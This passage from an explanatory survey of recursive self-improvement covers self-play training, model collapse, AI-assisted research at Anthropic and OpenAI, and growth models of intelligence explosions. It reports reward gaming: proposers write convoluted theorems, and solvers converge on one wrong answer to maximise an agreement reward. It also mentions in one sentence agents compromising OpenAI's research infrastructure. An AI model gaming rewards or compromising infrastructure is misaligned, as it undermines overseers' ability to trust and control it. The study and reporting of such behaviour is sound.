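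A proposer can exploit this kind of reward by writing tasks that are hard but useless. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, using a model that proves theorems in Lean. For each unsolved theorem in a set of 3,323 targets, the proposer wrote an easier, related one. When difficulty alone determined the reward, over 80 percent of the invented theorems eventually had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10 percent of the targets. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the normal length.

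The researchers added a third role, the *guide*, which scores each invented theorem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by the difficulty score, so a convoluted theorem earns little even if it is hard. A curve fitted to the results put the eventual share of solved targets at 67.1 percent, compared with 65.5 percent without the guide and about 7 points less for training on the targets alone. The guide's weights stayed fixed, and the researchers had refined its instructions by reading the invented theorems and looking for flaws, so the system's improvement relied partly on human judgment about what makes a good exercise.

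After 200 rounds, the model had solved more of the targets than a related model almost 100 times its size. This comparison favors the small model because it had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem, while the large one made four.

### A model that judges its own answers

Python and Lean can't score an essay. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues tried using the model itself as the judge. Their 70-billion-weight model wrote several answers to each prompt and scored each out of five. Training then made the best answer more likely and the worst less likely. Chen and colleagues call this the first widely noted example of "a genuinely recursive training loop", because the same weights produce both the answers and the scores.

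Over two rounds of this training, the share of answers that an outside judge preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 9.9 to 20.4 percent. The model also became a slightly better judge, with its agreement with human rankings rising from 78.7 to 81.7 percent. But its answers more than doubled in length, and the outside judge was another language model, of a kind known to favour long answers.

A model that trains on the marks it gives its own answers can reinforce its own mistakes. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a separate judge on pairs of answers whose ranking doesn't depend on the judge. A *challenger* writes tasks and a *solver* answers them. The system assumes that the solver's answer is better than the challenger's, because only the solver has practised answering. It also assumes that an answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of the task is better than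 one written in a single attempt.

The system improved through all ten rounds that the researchers ran. These are the average scores for a model with 4 billion weights:

| Version | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Judge fixed | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Judge retrained each round | 54.4 | 20.8 |

With a fixed judge, progress stopped after about three rounds. Retraining the judge added 4.4 of the 11.2 points gained on open-ended tasks, but only 1.7 of the 9.5 points gained on checkable tasks. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, most of the improvement didn't require this part of the improver to change.

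The assumed rankings were often wrong at first. When Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the pairs from the first round, it preferred the assembled answer only 21 percent of the time. By the later rounds that share had risen to 70 or 80 percent, apparently because the solver had become good enough at the smaller parts. The judge began as an existing reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer. All three roles learn, but people chose the judge's starting model, the two ranking rules and the training algorithm.

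### Changing the scaffold and the weights together

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat et al., 2026) combined weight training with scaffold editing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 studied the work of an agent built on another model, gpt-oss-120b, and could either rewrite the agent's scaffold or start a training run. On a test of matching Chinese criminal cases to 191 possible charges, scaffold edits raised accuracy from 13.5 to 50.0 percent before progress stalled. Weight training then raised it to 70.1 percent, but the training runs scored the agent's programs on the test cases, so the 70.1 percent isn't a held-out result. Claude's weights never changed, so the improver was fixed.

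*Evo²*, from October 2026, trains the improver instead. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evo²*, keep the model that performs the tasks fixed and train a second model to edit its scaffold. This second model writes an edit, examines the results and then recommends a revision, an idea from another branch of the search, or no further change. If V is the measured success rate, the reward for turning scaffold h into h′ is

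V(h′) − V(h).

An edit that raises the success rate from 40 to 46 percent therefore earns 0.06. The trained improver makes the next edits, and their results become new training data. On held-out tasks, the resulting scaffolds scored 82.1 percent on Polyglot and 48.3 percent on SWE-bench Verified, while the best competing methods scored 62.6 and 41.0 percent.

This is unusually direct training in self-modification, though the reward measures only an edit's immediate effect, not what later edits could build on it. The method's lead over others reflects both the weight training and a new search procedure. Without weight training, the search procedure raised the score of an agent using GPT-5 mini from 24.4 to 48.3 percent. *CoTrace* (2026) also combines the two kinds of change, and training the weights helped in one case but not in another.

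### Loss of variety and model collapse

Most of these loops level off quickly. Chu and colleagues tested two earlier self-play systems, and both began to decline after the second round. *π-Play* (2026) reports little or no gain after the second round for a system that trains search agents.

One cause is that training on high-scoring answers makes a model's answers more alike. Bailey and colleagues saw this when they switched to a common training algorithm that quickly made the solver almost deterministic. The solver then solved each invented theorem either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and the system did no better than one trained only on the target theorems.

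Repeated training on generated data can also remove variety by chance, even if every answer is equally good. Suppose a dataset holds ten different answers, A to J. A model learns to reproduce them in proportion, and ten random samples from it become the next dataset. The first might be

A, A, B, D, D, E, G, G, G, J.

C, F, H and I have disappeared, and no later round can bring them back because the next model never sees them. On average, 6.5 of the ten answers survive the first round. The chance that two random draws from the dataset differ starts at 90 percent and falls by a tenth in every round. The table compares this with a loop in which two of the ten answers in each new dataset come fresh from the original source:

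| Rounds | All answers generated | Two of ten answers fresh |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 53% | 71% |
| 10 | 31% | 70% |
| 20 | 11% | 70% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 70% |

A model trained only on its own output ends up giving one answer. Adding fresh data lets lost answers return, so variety falls but then levels off. Larger datasets slow the loss of variety, but rare answers still disappear first.

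This process is part of *model collapse*, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated in *Nature* in 2024 with models trained repeatedly on their own output. Chen and colleagues conclude that completely closed loops degrade, but that no practical system has to be one. Nobody has established how much outside data is enough to prevent this degradation.

### Errors that confirm themselves

Mistakes can build up in the same way. Suppose each new model gets 5 percent of the correct answers in its training data wrong and never corrects an error. After 20 rounds, 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, of the latest model's answers are correct. If a checker removes the wrong answers before each round, every model learns from correct data and gets 95 percent right. But the checker can't restore lost variety, so a loop may need both verified and fresh data.

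*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such a filter on a system much like Absolute Zero. The filter admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. In some runs, the solver answered each question 16 times, and each answer earned the fraction of the 16 that agreed with it, whether or not it was correct.

With the filter, the solver's accuracy at predicting outputs rose from about 14 percent to between 67 and 71 percent, even when it was rewarded only for agreement. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1 percent under every reward. The solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned the maximum reward. Solvers rewarded for correct answers failed too, because the training data filled up with programs whose output varied from run to run.

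In a simpler programming language where output never varies, solvers trained without the filter stayed near their starting level when rewarded for correct answers but still got much worse when rewarded for agreement. Both the filter and the reward can therefore matter, though on ordinary Python code no reward could make up for bad data.

Small leaks in the filter were hard to notice. When it let through 5 percent of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between the solver's agreement score and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate test questions didn't collapse until the leak was much larger.

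### Forgetting

Weight updates can also interfere with one another. When Zweiger and colleagues had SEAL learn a series of passages and kept each update, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) contrasts this with scaffold editing, where the weights are fixed and a system can't exceed what the best possible scaffold could get out of its model. Training can raise that limit, but each update may damage what earlier ones achieved. An agent that edits its scaffold can restore an old file, whereas undoing one weight update in a long series usually means giving up the later ones too.

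### New abilities or old ones

The most disputed explanation is that these loops mainly make a model more reliable at what it could already do, so they level off once it does those things reliably. A model that solves a problem on 2 percent of its attempts has a 99.4 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises the rate to 80 percent is very useful, but the model could already find the solution without it.

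Yang Yue and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Absolute Zero, tested this in 2025 by comparing models trained by reinforcement learning on checked answers with the models they started from. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models solved more problems when given hundreds of attempts. The training had made good answers more likely and narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

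In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues found that even random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by about 21 points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the gain must have come from something already in the model. Random rewards did little for Llama models. Absolute Zero's largest gains were also on Qwen models, so some of those gains may have the same source.

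AlphaZero is the clearest evidence on the other side, because it started from random weights and had no skill to bring out. For language models, the best evidence comes from an experiment by Bailey and colleagues. Ordinary reinforcement learning never solved 1,346 of the target theorems, despite about 1,200 attempts at each, and self-play solved almost 10 percent of these. Self-play also solved more of the full set than the original model did by repeated sampling alone. As it came closer to solving a target theorem, it trained on more of the easier theorems written for that target.

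The 10 percent figure probably overstates the difference. The researchers chose these theorems because one run had failed on them, and another run of the same method might have solved a few by luck. Self-play also had twice as many attempts in total. But self-play's lead on the full set doesn't depend on that selection, so the invented theorems probably helped the model reach proofs it would otherwise have been very unlikely to find.

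Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, show when such progress could continue. They treat theorems as points in a network, linked when they are related. If the network is well connected, a system that keeps proposing neighbours of theorems it has proved can increase the number of proved theorems exponentially. This result depends on assumptions about how well a trained prover handles nearby theorems, and a larger collection of theorems isn't necessarily more useful. In practice, proposers tend to drift toward complicated theorems of little importance, so Chen and Li also propose a way to reward variety.

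## AI systems that help to build their successors

The companies that make language models now use them to help develop the next ones. The improver is a whole organisation, including its researchers, computers and coding agents, and the successor is a new model that the organisation soon uses in the same work. This is the largest self-improving system in operation and the hardest to judge, because people take part in every round and the companies keep most of the details secret.

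### Small loops inside the large one

Some parts of AI development already run as loops that need nobody between one round and the next. Google DeepMind introduced one of them, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. An engineer supplies a program, marks the parts that may change and writes the code that scores it. The system then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a parent program from an archive, along with a few others as examples.
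2. Ask a Gemini model to edit the parent.
3. Run the edited program and score it.
4. Store the program and its score in the archive.

Google used AlphaEvolve to optimize the computing systems that train and run Gemini. Some of the targets were *kernels*, small programs that each perform one operation on a chip.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Gain on that part | Effect on the whole |
|---|---|---|
| A matrix multiplication kernel | 23% faster | Gemini's training takes 1% less time |
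| The rule that assigns jobs to machines in data centres | – | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity |
| A kernel for attention, a central operation in language models | Up to 32.5% faster | Not published |

The gain of 23 percent shrank to 1 percent because matrix multiplication in this kernel was a small part of training. If it took up a share f of the time, then

f × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01, so f ≈ 0.05.

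Even a kernel that took no time would have shortened training by only about 5 percent. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the time taken by the other parts of a process limits the total gain from speeding up one part.

Gemini models wrote the edits that made Gemini cheaper to train, so this is a feedback loop. But the savings make Gemini better at writing kernels only if its developers spend them on improving it. Google DeepMind's researchers called the gains moderate and noted that each round of feedback took months.

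Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published a much smaller loop called autoresearch in March 2026. A coding agent edits the script that trains a small language model, runs it for five minutes and measures the error on validation text. If the error has fallen, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the old script. It then tries another edit. In about two days, the agent tried some 700 changes to Karpathy's own training project and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to train a larger model to the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, by 11 percent, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

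This acceptance rule is greedy and uses the same validation text for hundreds of comparisons, so some of the 20 changes could have passed by luck. The retest on a larger model partly guards against this. A five-minute test also favours changes that help early in training. AIDE, an older agent from Weco AI, works on similar scripts but stores its attempts in a tree, so it can go back to an earlier version.

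The 11 percent applies to a whole training run, but that run lasts under two hours. Testing 700 edits on a leading model would be impractical, because such a model takes weeks or months to train. The agent's discoveries also don't improve the agent itself, because the model it trains is far too small to replace the one that proposes the edits.

Anthropic gives each new Claude model a similar task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Anthropic reports an average speed-up of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

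The size of these speed-ups depends on how much waste the starting code contains, so it doesn't predict the savings on a real training run. The comparison between models is more informative because, like imp@k, it keeps the starting point fixed and changes only the improver. The newer model did far better, but the comparison can't show how much the older models contributed to building it.

Claude agents have also worked on the open question of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem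 and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

### What the companies count

Most AI research has no such scoring rule, so the companies count what they can, such as how much code their models write. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar figure in April for the share of OpenAI's code that its models write or help to write.

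Anthropic also tracks how often Claude finishes a programming session without corrections. On the most open-ended problems, the rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one of these sessions, Claude investigated a routine upgrade that had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. It tested one setting after another until it found the debugging flag responsible. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days.

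OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures how much work researchers hand over to AI agents. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. This doesn't mean that the agents could replace that many researchers, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. By November, some researchers were using up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

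A follow-up in November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), has the subtitle *The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents finish a research task with no human help:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
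| Monitoring training runs | – | 79% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | – | 25% |

The rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. But the difference between 79 and 25 percent shows that an agent can take over one part of a project while people still have to do the next.

### From lines of code to research progress

Anthropic itself considers the eightfold rise in code almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, tried to estimate the real gain for researchers. Kwa (2026) assumes that they used to spend half their time coding, and uses a standard economic formula:

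research output = √(code × other work).

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

If researchers always needed code in fixed proportion to ideas and analysis, they could at most double their output of both even if coding took no time, because that would free only the half of their day they spend coding. An eightfold rise in code therefore means that researchers found the extra code worth writing, or that they wrote it even though it was of little use.

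Some evidence supports the second explanation. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers with access to AI wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per completed task. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long, Kwa's rough central estimate, the gain for researchers falls to about 2. People also use AI to write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a viewer for the links between a project's tasks. Kwa estimates a gain of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree.

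Two and a half times the labour doesn't make research two and a half times faster, because experiments also need computing. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which the overall pace is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing^0.45.

With computing held constant, a labour gain of 2.83 raises the pace by a factor of 1.77. Doubling the pace would take a labour gain of about 3.5.

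Success rates are a more relevant measure, but at both companies an AI model decides whether a session succeeded. OpenAI's September analysis left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, which in research are often the ones that need the most thought. A routine script also counts as much as a decisive experiment. And as agents improve, researchers give them different tasks, so the March and October rates may cover different work.

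Researchers' own estimates are no more reliable. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be just as well off with no AI assistance if its technical staff could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Redwood Research considers a gain that large very unlikely.

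METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower. Better tools have probably reversed that result, but the experiment has become hard to repeat because many developers now refuse to do some of the work without AI (METR, 2026). The developers who still take part are probably those who benefit least from AI.

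### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how fast the models themselves improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does this with internal data that no outside group had seen before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had a team at the company from 12 August to 29 October, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

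Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. They compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
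| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone would also be consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise steady pace.

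METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20 percent without AI.

The 80 percent figure is the most important one in the assessment for recursion, and the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up are also missing. Cotra works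 at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

METR received no compensation except free use of Anthropic's models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

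Cotra calculates how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double the pace of AI progress. Training computing is growing no faster than before, so all the extra progress has to come from better algorithms, which would need to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, this takes the square of that speed-up in labour, or four to nine times as much. Cotra puts today's gain at about ten, since each new improvement takes more work to find than the last. This is far above Kwa's 2.5 for the spring of 2026. Both numbers are calculated rather than measured, and they rest on different assumptions. Newer models may also explain part of the difference.

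### A threshold met in expectation

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

The company's public statements put it closer to this threshold as 2026 went on. In April, the documentation for Mythos Preview described the acceleration as "well short of" a doubling. In August, a public risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty, with a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"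 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

At the start of November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argued on 6 November that the company had already crossed it. Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on the progress it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy accepts either basis, so Anthropic could declare the threshold met without agreeing with METR that the pace had already doubled.

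### What people still do

OpenAI classified its agents' work using a list of research activities from the organisation Epoch AI, which runs from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analysing, to communicating the results. Agents did more of every kind of work in August 2026 than in January, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of their output. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in to help at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

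People at both companies still make the main decisions:

- They choose the directions of research. Anthropic's agents could close 97 percent of a gap, but its researchers decided that this gap was worth closing.
- They judge unclear results, which includes deciding which findings to trust and when an approach is a dead end.
- They commit large amounts of computing. An agent can run many small experiments, but people decide which ideas go into a full training run.
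- They approve releases and order pauses. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

Anthropic has tried to test the second of these abilities. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various Claude models only the earlier work and asked them to suggest the next step. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best model of November 2025.

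The test favours the models because the researcher had chosen badly in all 129 cases. In another 127 cases where the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Claude may therefore be useful as a second opinion well before it can direct a project.

As agents take over more of the work, the tasks left to people increasingly limit how fast it goes. Anthropic's engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, so an AI reviewer reads each change before the company merges it. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The company also reports having far more ideas and projects than it can pursue.

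Computing power is another limit. In August 2026, new security rules cut OpenAI's use of computing power for reinforcement learning on its most advanced models, the Astra class, by 59.2 percent in a week. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power. A research organisation like this has a long queue of experiments and will use whatever computing power it can get, so faster coding alone mainly lengthens the queue.

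### Whether this is recursive self-improvement

Mowshowitz believes that the loop is close to closing, perhaps within a year if current trends continue, partly because progress has already sped up with people still involved and partly because METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also stresses METR's finding. However, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of specific bottlenecks, so outsiders have to take the finding largely on trust.

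Anthropic argues that the judgement its models lack may matter less than it seems. Ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. Even if people kept choosing every research direction, each person could direct much more work than before. Models may also acquire judgement in time, as they have acquired other skills they once lacked.

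Others hold that a loop involving people in every important decision is not recursive self-improvement. eWeek describes OpenAI's agents as "a parallel execution layer around human researchers". METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". OpenAI and Anthropic write only of progress toward recursive self-improvement, by which they mean systems that can build their successors alone. For decades, engineers have used computers to design faster ones, and few people would describe that as machines improving themselves.

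The disagreement over the chip comparison is about how much of the improvement has to come from the product itself. A better chip speeds up the simulations that engineers run, but it doesn't suggest a new design. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, finds faults in training runs and sometimes designs the experiments. If METR is right that AI causes most of the acceleration, each model substantially speeds up work on its successor, and the process is recursive in the relevant sense. It is still a weak example, because people set the goals and decide which changes to accept.

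The evidence for this would be much stronger with a control like the one proposed for robots, where everything else improves but the improver stays the same. A company would need one team to develop new models for a year using only its 2025 assistants, while a second team with equal staff and computing used the latest ones. No company is likely to accept that delay. METR's comparison with the earlier pace is the nearest substitute, but Anthropic's staff, computing and methods also changed between the two periods.

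## Whether the gains compound

Even a real feedback loop can fade if improvements become harder to find. If AI doubles research effort but the next improvement takes twice as much work, progress continues at the old rate. So Yudkowsky's question about returns remains open even if METR is right that AI now causes most of the acceleration at Anthropic.

### The growth model

Most attempts to answer the question start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for technology in general:

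dA/dt = E^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of AI software, E is the amount of research effort, and the exponent λ is the return to that effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, they make progress less than twice as fast because they partly duplicate one another's work. β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth the same team can achieve.

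With a fixed team of people, growth slows for any β above 0. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work out what changes once AI does all the research. Let A measure how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. Research effort then rises in proportion to A, so

dA/dt = c·A^(1+λ−β),

where c is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c·A^(λ−β), which rises with A if λ is greater than β. The ratio r = λ/β therefore decides the outcome. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, runs steadily if r is exactly 1 and fades if r is below 1.

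Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 1, an r of 1.2 makes β about 0.83 and this factor about 0.89. An r of 0.8 makes β 1.25 and the factor about 1.19. If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones take:

| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5th | 3.8 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 10th | 2.1 months | 6 months | 29 months |
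| 20th | 0.7 months | 6 months | 161 months |

At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 55 months. Nobody expects that to happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives one reason, which is that the equation assumes every improvement helps at once, while a real loop takes time, for instance to train the next model. If each trip around the loop takes at least a month, at most 55 trips fit into 55 months, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite by a fixed date. Software must also reach physical and computational limits eventually, and r has to fall below 1 before then.

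### How large r is

Researchers can estimate r from a period of steady progress. If the growth rate of A is constant, the growth in effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which gives

r = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of E).

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that AI's efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. In natural log units, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

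Other estimates come from computer chess, in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, and from branches of AI research, in work by Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*:

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
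| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the efficiency of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only one of these ranges lies entirely above 1. The chess estimate has the best data, because the developers of the open-source program Stockfish record the tests they run and the strength each change adds. Ho and Whitfill had to measure research effort by counting published authors, which is a poor measure of effort at companies that publish little. Epoch AI cites a much lower estimate, about 0.3, for the US economy as a whole.

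The figures for AI may also be too high, because computing power grew quickly over the same years and some of the progress depended on it. Tadepalli cites Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who analyzed a nearly 7,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They attribute a factor of about 2,700 to changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training, which leaves a factor of only 2.6 for everything else. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise r.

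Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, then calculate how fast an acceleration could be. With these values, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months. But a λ above 1 means that each researcher achieves more when there are more researchers, whereas the usual assumption is that they get in one another's way. With the same r and λ = 1, reaching the tenfold pace would take about 23 months, because the ratio r determines whether progress speeds up, but the difference between λ and β determines how quickly.

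### When AI speeds up only part of the work

The calculation so far assumes that AI does all the research. Tadepalli's model covers the period when people still do some of it. In this model, a lasting acceleration requires both that AI become cheaper to run fast enough and that the share of tasks only people can do shrink fast enough. The estimate for the first condition is the 1.07 given above. The estimate for the second is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

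If the first condition fails, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks without supplying enough extra labour. If the second fails, the remaining human tasks limit overall progress, however cheap AI becomes. Both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations that drew the inputs from plausible ranges. Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not a probability, because the ranges reflect noisy past data.

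Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe how partial automation can produce a *growth spurt* that ends. Suppose training a model takes 100 units of computing, 50 for each of two processes, and AI can improve only the second. Each time AI doubles that process's efficiency, the total falls:

| Doublings of the second process's efficiency | Total computing | Gain from the latest doubling |
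|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 75 | 33% |
| 2 | 62.5 | 20% |
| 3 | 56.3 | 11% |
| 4 | 53.1 | 6% |

If AI speeds up only one part of the research process, Amdahl's law implies that each further speedup by the same factor saves less time than the last. Progress picks up again only if AI starts to speed up the other parts too. Some improvements also have low ceilings. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast by using the rest.

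### If experiments need hardware

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model this by replacing E with a combination of research labour L and computing for experiments K:

E = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ is the importance of computing, and σ measures how easily labour can substitute for it. The case σ = 1 needs a separate formula, E = K^γ · L^(1−γ). With γ = ½ and the computing held constant, adding AI researchers multiplies research effort as follows:

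| Increase in AI researchers | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 times | 266 | 32 | 2.00 |

When σ is 0.5, no number of researchers can more than double the effort. The condition for acceleration changes accordingly:

- If σ is above 1, r still has to exceed 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1−γ). With Greenblatt's weight of 0.45 for computing, that is about 1.8, which only the estimate for language models reaches.
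- If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since a fixed team of people could then produce an explosion without AI.

They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of 2.58 implies that labour and computing substitute for each other easily. But if a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the latest model, experiments were becoming more expensive, and the estimate falls to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this result is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which adding researchers without adding experiments produces no progress.

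The data aren't enough to determine which version is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which final training runs used only 10 percent of research and development computing and experiments used the rest.

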